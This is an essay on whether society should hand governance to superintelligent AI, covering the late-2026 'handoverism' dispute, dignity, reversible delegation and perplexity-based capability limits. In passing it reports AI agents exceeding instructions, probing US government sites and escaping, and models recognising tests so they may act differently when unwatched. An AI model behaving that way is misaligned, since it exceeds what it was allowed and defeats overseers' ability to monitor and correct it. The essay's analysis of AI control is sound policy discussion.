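Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a company can count them. But people might not agree on whether a machine had governed well, because they disagree about what makes a government better. For instance, they disagree about how much growth to give up for greater equality.

Even for results that everyone dislikes, evidence would accumulate very slowly. Suppose people want to be sure that a machine running a country would cause a disaster, such as a famine or a major war, less than once a century on average. To reach the usual 95% confidence, they would have to watch it govern for about 300 years without a disaster, because a machine that caused exactly one a century on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 years without one. They could instead try it in 30 countries for ten years, but then a fault in the machine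 might affect all 30 at once.

A driverless car also can't repeal the law that lets a regulator recall it, whereas a machine with full power to govern could change the rules for its own dismissal. If people stopped it from changing those rules, they would not have given it full power.

A country could hand over some parts of government more safely. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. Voters don't understand much monetary policy, but they can see whether prices are rising too fast, and Parliament can change the target or take the power back. A machine could perhaps do the Bank's job on the same terms. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), doubt that even an AI with general human-level abilities would lead to a bureaucracy with no people. They may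 be right, but a machine could take over a large part of a government's work without replacing every official.

Some writers want to hand over much more than interest rates. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, lists five versions of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who seems to favour "God". Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

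Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. This is a strong objection, because people would have to check the AI's aims before handing over control and could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards. If they could somehow be certain it was benevolent, the case for handing over control would be much stronger, and the main remaining objection would be that even a kind ruler needs legitimacy.

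### The dispute of late 2026

On 22 October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard that he later adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he accused the AI industry of quietly accepting a future in which machines run companies and governments. He said that people don't agree that this would be good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and that he despised this consensus.

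Ball's main evidence was the labour market. He said that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there now is. This shows that capable AI can spread more slowly than people expect. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do every part of a job, which nobody has yet built. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go. Kulveit and colleagues worry about that kind of competition.

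Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, opens with an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that the permanent disempowerment of humanity was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possible futures. She objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. According to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), she has also estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Nobody seems to have run a survey that could confirm her estimate.

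Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman told a conference the same month that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea".

Neither named Anthropic, but the Axios article did three days later. Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some employees expected people to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems and thought this would often be right. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also cited a February newspaper interview in which Amodei said people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people, and had suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute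 resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But Mills also quoted him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which people would make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that he separates automation from governance. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", as Altman had, but has a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Castro adds that Amodei compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, saying that a ruler who decides faster than a parliament still has no right to replace it. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating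 slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the denial consistent with all the public statements by Amodei that he knows of. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected the view that Ball describes.

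Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction. An AI that makes a life-critical decision in an operating theatre, or leads a research project, is not governing a country. The remark about distributing resources fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as one possibility and said that the distribution could derive from human values. The remarks show that he expects AI to take over a great many decisions, but not that he wants it to rule.

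The companies also had commercial reasons to take part in this argument. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading about a week before Amodei's reply, and the public tends to dislike the idea of handover. All three companies sell systems that do more and more work without people.

Amodei's distinction rules out a deliberate handover but does little to prevent a gradual one, whether or not he is sincere. Governing consists of tasks such as drafting budgets, setting interest rates, deciding who qualifies for a benefit and choosing which tax returns to inspect. A country could automate these one at a time, each for a good reason and with better results, without ever voting on whether AI should govern. Ministers would still sign the laws, but they might understand the options about as well as the child who owned the trillion-dollar company.

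Mowshowitz accuses nearly everyone in the dispute of having no plan. He argues that most AI companies know people don't want to hand control to AI, but that every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

The researcher Boaz Barak proposes instead that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent the latter from becoming able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type, but replies that the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two running everything. That would prevent a single machine from ruling, but each person might still leave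 nearly every decision to their own AI.

Mowshowitz is right that nobody has a worked-out plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. That doesn't prove such a plan is impossible, and OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people a few days before his essay appeared. But his charge does make it harder to reject handing over control while building superintelligence as fast as possible, because anyone who does both needs to explain what will keep people in charge.

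### What makes a delegation reversible

People often delegate decisions without becoming powerless, because they can usually take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A legal right to end an arrangement doesn't guarantee that people have such a means.

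The Dutch East India Company is an example. In 1602 the Dutch government gave it a charter for 21 years, after which the government could have let the company's powers lapse. But the company brought in a great deal of money and had its own ships, soldiers and forts in Asia, and the government kept renewing the charter. The charter lapsed at the end of 1799, when the company was already bankrupt.

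To take a decision back from a machine, people need a way to find out that something is wrong without relying only on the machine's reports, and they need someone else who can do the work. A hospital that stops training doctors to read scans will see no difference at first, because it still has the doctors it trained earlier. If it resumes training after 20 years, many of those doctors will have retired, and training a new one takes more than ten years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies, which see the savings from replacing staff immediately but discover only later that they have lost the people who could maintain their systems.

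The hospital could protect itself by having its doctors read a share of the scans without AI every week. This would keep up their skills and show how often they and the machine disagree. It would cost money, and the doctors might miss a few more tumours, so a hospital under pressure would be tempted to stop. A regulator could remove some of that pressure by requiring every hospital to do the same.

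AI companies face this problem in their own work. The Straits Times, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that each new version of Claude speeds up the development of the next. This figure doesn't show that Claude decides what to build. Amodei has said that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be.

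Anthropic could tell its engineers tomorrow to write all the code themselves. If contributions are a fair measure of the work, they would have to produce more than ten times as much as they do now to keep the same pace. Otherwise the company would slow down while its rivals carried on. The engineers also need to be able to find faults in what Claude writes, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work the leading companies have automated. Mowshowitz mentions that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get regular reports on this.

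## Human dignity beside a superior intelligence

Amodei objects to rule by AI by comparing it with autocracy. People who make this objection think humans would lose something even if a machine governed well. Many people call what would be lost dignity, but they use the word in at least three senses.

Dignity can mean equal worth, which every person has without earning it. It can mean rank, in this case humanity's position as the most intelligent species on Earth. Rank is the oldest sense, since the Romans used *dignitas* for the standing of a senator or magistrate. Dignity can also mean self-government, in which people make the decisions that shape their lives. People can lose dignity in one sense and keep it in the others. If machines became more intelligent than people but still obeyed them, as Turing imagined, people would lose their rank but keep their worth and their power to decide.

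### Equal worth

To show that superior machines threaten equal worth, someone would need an argument like this:

1. People have worth because they are intelligent.
2. The more intelligent a being is, the more worth it has.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than any person.
4. So it would have more worth than any person.

The second step would cause trouble even without machines, because people differ a great deal in intelligence. A professor of physics and a man with a learning disability have one vote each, and killing either is the same crime. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson, who owned hundreds of slaves, did not live by this principle, but it applies to a machine as much as to Newton.

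Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a person's worth doesn't depend on usefulness. Something with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, he wrote, but a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. A company that replaces its accountant with a cheaper machine has found an equivalent for her work, but not for her as a person.

Kant based dignity on reason, specifically the ability to recognise moral laws and act on them. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, declares that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and adds that they have reason and conscience. If reason gives people dignity, a being with more reason might have more dignity.

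The usual answer is that reason works as a threshold. The philosopher John Rawls compared it in 1971 to a circle, where every point inside is equally inside, however close it is to the centre. A superintelligence that could recognise moral reasons would also be inside the circle, without pushing anyone out. Kant wrote about rational beings in general and did not assume they were all human.

The threshold has its own problems. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia seem to fall below it, though nearly everyone believes they have full worth. Someone also has to decide where to set it. People have generally set it to include themselves and exclude pigs, even though pigs are fairly intelligent. A superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and set it higher, so that only minds like its own qualify. People who defend factory farming on the ground that pigs are less intelligent would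 find it hard to object. They could say instead that worth depends on being able to suffer, which humans would still be able to do however intelligent machines became, but this would also strengthen the case for pigs.

The law has drawn the circle of legal persons differently at different times. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that Roman law treated slaves as property, and that English common law treated a husband and wife as one person, the husband. He thinks states could make an AI system a legal person today but shouldn't. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. With superintelligence, he worries that humanity may no longer "control the pen that draws that circle", and that people may have to ask whether machines will recognise them.

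Losing control of a superintelligence would be a disaster for people, but it would not make them worth less. A slave in Rome had the same worth as his owner, which is why owning him was wrong. A superintelligence could violate people's equal worth, as other people often have, but its intelligence alone would not reduce that worth.

### How people have responded to losing their rank

By definition, a superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans, so the only question is how much losing first place in intelligence matters. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had wounded human pride three times. Copernicus had shown that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that humans were animals, and Freud thought his own work had shown that people were not masters of their own minds. The United Nations still declared everyone equal in dignity in 1948, so people can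 evidently lose some of their status and continue to believe in equal worth.

Machines have already beaten some people at their life's work. The chess champion Garry Kasparov took his 1997 defeat by Deep Blue badly, hinting that human experts had secretly helped it, but by 2017 he was encouraging people to work with intelligent machines. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months before Lee's match, helped DeepMind test the program and said it had made him a better player.

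Other professionals improved too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better moves and tried new ideas more often after superhuman programs appeared. Lee had lost the chance to be the best, but only a few players ever had that chance, and everyone else had always faced somebody they couldn't beat.

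Mathematicians faced the same situation in 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at their world congress in Philadelphia in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at his job very soon, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng, another new medallist, expected mathematicians to supply the ideas while AI worked out the technical details. As AI improved, they would count more of the work as details. Mathematicians have dealt with computers this way until now, but it works only while there is still some kind of mathematics that machines can't do.

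Four months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which no human has read in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move by AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake.

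Many mathematicians are unhappy about this, for different reasons. A young reader who wrote to the blog Computational Complexity (*The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, 2026) feared that AI would soon make people like them useless, but thought it could not take away the pleasure of understanding. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes some mathematicians as excited and others as grieving, and its author feels both. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls her essay "an existential crisis of a post". In June the mathematician Michael Harris noted in *Knowledge Collapse* that the vast majority of his colleagues were carrying on as usual.

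Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, told the July congress that people have many goals in doing mathematics, and that achieving one used to help them achieve the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually came to understand it and could explain it to others. Now a machine can solve the problem without anyone understanding the solution. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for explaining proofs and finding better ones.

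Any number of people can understand a theorem, even if a machine understood it before them, but only one person can be the first to prove it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once. This seems right for those who mainly want to understand, but anyone who hoped to be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have lost that chance.

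People can also lose interest in a subject when somebody else is too far ahead. Early in his career, the mathematician William Thurston proved a string of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could explain them. Others left the field and it declined. He concluded that people wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not just be given the answers. If machines have this effect on all of mathematics, there may be few people left to use Litt's library.

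De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. By their definition, the 17 million lines of code are not a proof, so mathematics is not under threat. The definition protects a worthwhile activity but not mathematicians' rank, because the code still establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which no mathematician had managed since 1859.

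Losing rank seems to hurt most for people who have built their lives on being the best or being first. That is a real loss, but most people never had such a position. For young mathematicians, losing rank also threatens their livelihoods, which is a more pressing problem than wounded pride.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, denies that AI outranks people. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a machine without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She accepts that a machine can have superhuman speed or accuracy, but thinks it would have to be more than human in other respects to be called superhuman. She argues that people who call AI superhuman suggest that solving problems is all there is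 to being human, and encourage others to value human agency less.

Vallor is right that a machine can do better on every exam and still not be a better friend or a braver person. Her description of AI as merely calculating is less convincing today. She also relies on the claim that current systems have no feelings or consciousness and are, in her words, "dark inside". That may well be true, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and a future machine might be conscious. People who base their dignity on machines feeling nothing would have to worry that research on consciousness could undermine it.

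Vallor's objection also doesn't make the machines easier to control. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unpredictable AI into critical infrastructure is dangerous. A machine that felt nothing could still run a power grid in a way nobody could understand.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, even power that its holder never uses. Suppose a slave has a kindly master who never beats him, gives few orders and lets him live much as he likes. The slave would be almost free if freedom meant only that nobody interfered with him. Pettit thinks he isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave therefore has to watch his master's moods and keep him happy. A dog with a kind owner also lacks this kind of freedom. One sign that people have it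 is that they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate the people it governed unless they had an effective way to challenge its decisions. Building a machine that couldn't change its own aims would not solve the problem, because people would then live under the will of whoever had set those aims. If nobody else could change the aims either, they would be like a constitution that people could never amend.

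The political philosopher David Estlund rejects the idea that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she has no right to empty his fridge. Similarly, working out the best tax rate would not give a machine the right to impose it. Experts could still rule under this argument, but they would need something besides expertise, such as the consent of the people they govern.

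Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to capable machines. He held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A junior doctor has reason to avoid harming her patients. If she will harm fewer of them by following the hospital pharmacist's rules on doses than by working out each dose herself, the rules have authority over her, even if she doesn't understand the pharmacology. A superintelligence could have authority over many decisions in this way. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. The doctor would have no duty to marry the man a machine chose for her, even if it chose better than she would.

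People also need to know that they are doing better. The hospital can compare how patients fare with and without the pharmacist's rules. A superintelligence that ran the whole health service might change so much that nobody could tell how patients would have fared without it, and it could influence the figures people used to judge it.

### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, combines these ideas into six tests for any machine with a role in government. He applies them to a fairly modest proposal in which a superintelligence has authority over a single area, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the machine's role, and must renew it regularly. He assumes the machine at least tries to do its job.

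| Test | What people must be able to do | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Understand the reasons for its decisions well enough to judge them | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Make it explain itself, and penalise it for doing badly | In doubt, but better technology may help |
| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | In doubt, but better technology may help |
| Non-domination | Effectively challenge its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
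| Subsidiarity | Keep it to tasks that lower levels of government can't manage | Fails, but better institutions may help |
| Resilience | Cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions may help |

The four failures follow from the capability gap, whoever builds the machine. Subsidiarity, for example, fails because a parliament pleased with the machine's work on the treaty may keep voting to give it more tasks, which is gradual disempowerment. Resilience fails because everyone depends on one machine. Several machines that check each other might solve that problem.

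Rost thinks no redesign of institutions would be enough to secure legitimacy and non-domination, because existing theories of both assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A citizen who disagrees with a judge can read the judgment and look for mistakes. If no human could follow the judge's reasoning, political philosophers would have to explain, for the first time, what it could mean to justify a decision to that citizen, or for her to contest it.

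He also points out that the usual safeguards would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but its governor still has to answer questions from politicians, who can eventually replace the governor. Suppose three such safeguards each miss a serious abuse one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if they all depend on the same officials understanding what the machine has done, all three could miss it one time in ten.

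Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Engineers might solve the first problem, but not the second. But people may be able to judge a machine's case for an answer without following how it found the answer, just as they can check two factors of a large number without knowing how someone found them. If so, a superintelligence could pass the legitimacy test on some questions. It would probably still fail on many political questions, which have no quick check.

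Since the tests come from democratic theory, Rost considers whether a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get varied results. For example, central banks do quite well on accountability, while a program that American courts use to predict reoffending does badly on legitimacy. This shows that a human institution can pass, but not that a superintelligence ever could, so his conclusion mainly interests people who already care about understanding and challenging those who govern them. That is a large group, but Raz's followers could reasonably ask for a test that gives more weight to results.

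### Whether a machine that people can dismiss still dominates them

A spam filter doesn't dominate anyone, because any user can turn it off and lose very little. A machine that ran a country's hospitals and courts would be different. As Rost also notes, a legal right to dismiss it is of little use to people who can't exercise that right in practice.

How well a right of dismissal protects people depends heavily on what dismissal costs. Suppose that replacing the machine would cost each household $2,000 in disruption. Its decisions could then leave every household up to $2,000 worse off before dismissing it became worthwhile. If people noticed only a quarter of their losses, that figure would be $8,000. By this measure, a right of dismissal reduces domination without ending it. The same is true of elections, which also cost something and in which voters also overlook many of their losses.

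The right to dismiss the machine also belongs to voters as a group. If its decisions favoured 60% of them at the expense of the rest, it could win every vote. Pettit's theory therefore requires ways for individuals to challenge particular decisions, for instance in a court that can overturn them. If only the company that owned the machine could dismiss it, the company's managers would dominate everybody else.

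Rome sometimes gave one man nearly unlimited power for up to six months. The classic example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost argues that this worked because the dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of this would apply to a superintelligence, so people would have to rely on its corrigibility.

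### The Vatican's position

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter on Catholic teaching) that deals with AI and human dignity. On 30 October he summarized its main points for a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life. That address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), starts from the claim that nothing about AI's future is fixed, so people are responsible for guiding it, changing it and sometimes refusing it. He prefers a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control.

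He then repeats a passage from the encyclical saying that machines have no body or experience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He regards them as instruments, not persons. In his view, giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront a faceless entity. Chesterman has a similar worry about the driverless car.

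His third point, on self-government, is that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". He mentions people who may be treated as mere data once their names are on a list of suspects or in a border database. An official who approves a machine's choices every few seconds would not meet his standard, because her control is neither informed nor effective. In the encyclical he writes that AI must be "disarmed", and in October he urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

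Leo XIV also wants the benefits of AI to reach the people who need them most. He ends by saying that perhaps the most urgent problem is that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions to put them into practice. He asks for common standards, independent supervision, and ways to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to compensate people for harm. Pettit asks for much the same on non-religious grounds.

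Catholics believe that human dignity comes from God, who made people in his image, so no machine could reduce it by being clever. For those who share his faith, the Pope's account of equal worth is therefore very secure. His account of machines is less so, because it depends on their having no inner life. If machines turned out to have one, people would not lose any worth, but they would have to share the world with other beings who also had it.

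### Living beside greater minds

For most of history, most people have believed that they shared the world with greater minds. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, angels have intelligence and will, and are more perfect than any visible creature. Few Catholics find this humiliating. On this view, being less intelligent than someone else is not undignified, and what matters is how the more intelligent party treats you. A child doesn't lose dignity because his mother can do sums that he can't, but he would if she mocked him for it.

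This is a good answer to wounded pride, but it is less helpful on self-government, since believers trust angels to be good and nobody yet has a comparable reason to trust a superintelligence. An essay on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH expresses the hope that machines smarter than us might be more reasonable too. They might be, but if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

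The same essay also suggests that machines might be the ones who suffer the indignity. It argues that if machines can have values, they are persons, and anyone who wants to impose our values on them is advocating slavery. This argument is hasty, because parents pass on their values to their children without enslaving them, and a machine can pursue an aim, as a chess program does, without having needs of its own. But if a machine did have needs, the people who controlled it might be in the position of Pettit's kindly master.

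Psalm 8 praises God for making people a little lower than the angels and giving them dominion over the rest of creation. A superintelligence might end that dominion and leave people only the lower rank.

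## Limiting how far machines exceed people

Corrigibility, debate and a right of dismissal are all ways of living with a large capability gap. Some people would rather keep the gap small. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can control a machine only if they can tell well enough what it is doing and what will come of it.
2. In general, the further the machine exceeds them, the less they can tell.
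3. Nobody yet knows how to make up for this when the gap is very large.
4. So until somebody does, people should limit the gap.

The second premise has exceptions, such as Lean proofs, but it fits the results of Engels and colleagues' oversight games. To act on the argument, people also need a way to measure the gap and someone who can stop a company from widening it.

### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and Brockman made this case on 30 November 2026. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, and they want every leading laboratory to promise the same. They think even perfect alignment would not guarantee human control.

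They propose two principles. The first is "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which Faisal says could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a laboratory should pass each new threshold only after demonstrating that it has sufficient safeguards. This would put the burden of proof on the laboratory, whereas now its critics usually have to show that a model is dangerous.

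The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a sensible place to start, but laboratories may already struggle to meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model alarming. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models now recognise tests so well that people are losing the ability to tell how the models would behave unwatched. The researcher concludes that slowing down won't limit the long-term risk enough.

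Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories keep to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented on OpenAI's post the next day that it was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the text as it stands, since an unspecified limit that nobody enforces doesn't constrain anyone. OpenAI presents it only as a starting point, but the company was at a similar point in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that the company didn't know how to design a mechanism for this.

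A company can restrain itself without a shared rule. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It had already paused in July. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements OpenAI made after the July incident had proved insufficient.

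So a leading company can stop, at least for a while. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and which safeguards would be enough. Altman and Brockman say the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They want shared rules mainly for this reason, since a cautious laboratory otherwise falls behind a careless one.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. (Models really predict tokens, which are often pieces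 of words.)

To calculate the score, researchers show the model text that it didn't see in training and look at the probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability given to the correct word)

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes a root. If the model gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, their product would be 1/16 and its square root 1/4, so the perplexity would be 4. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

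Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

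If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and the new mathematics. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is hard to choose a threshold in advance.

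Loss does have advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A laboratory can also measure it before a model has learned to work as an agent, so it could stop training early.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes Pachocki's idea and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

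Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code, and the training rewards its successes. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

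Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it may be excellent at everything else. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

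Finally, a limit on pretraining could make training riskier, because it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to give models aims that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and each company may prefer a measure that suits it, but Kaplan's examples are OpenAI's models, and independent work supports his first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore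 52% as fast, with a likely range of 35% to 75%.

If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those companies, partly because under a cap they would put all their effort into the methods it still allowed.

Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would still do some good, provided that a reasonable third party judged whether companies were complying. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force. A company that broke the cap, or a thief who stole the methods, could then make several years' progress very quickly. They would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods as well, though this would be harder to enforce than a limit on the use of data centres.

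### Whether one number can track the gap

Perplexity measures how well a machine predicts text, but the gap between machines and people also depends on people's abilities. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By this measure, machines overtook people years ago, with models that nobody feared. A model's perplexity also stays the same if people become better at overseeing machines, so it can't indicate when a limit should be loosened.

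An overall capability score can also hide differences that matter for control. Suppose one machine beats its overseers by 10 points in both mathematics and persuasion, while another is 40 points worse than they are at mathematics but 60 points better at persuasion. Both are 10 points ahead on average, but the second could probably talk its overseers into almost anything.

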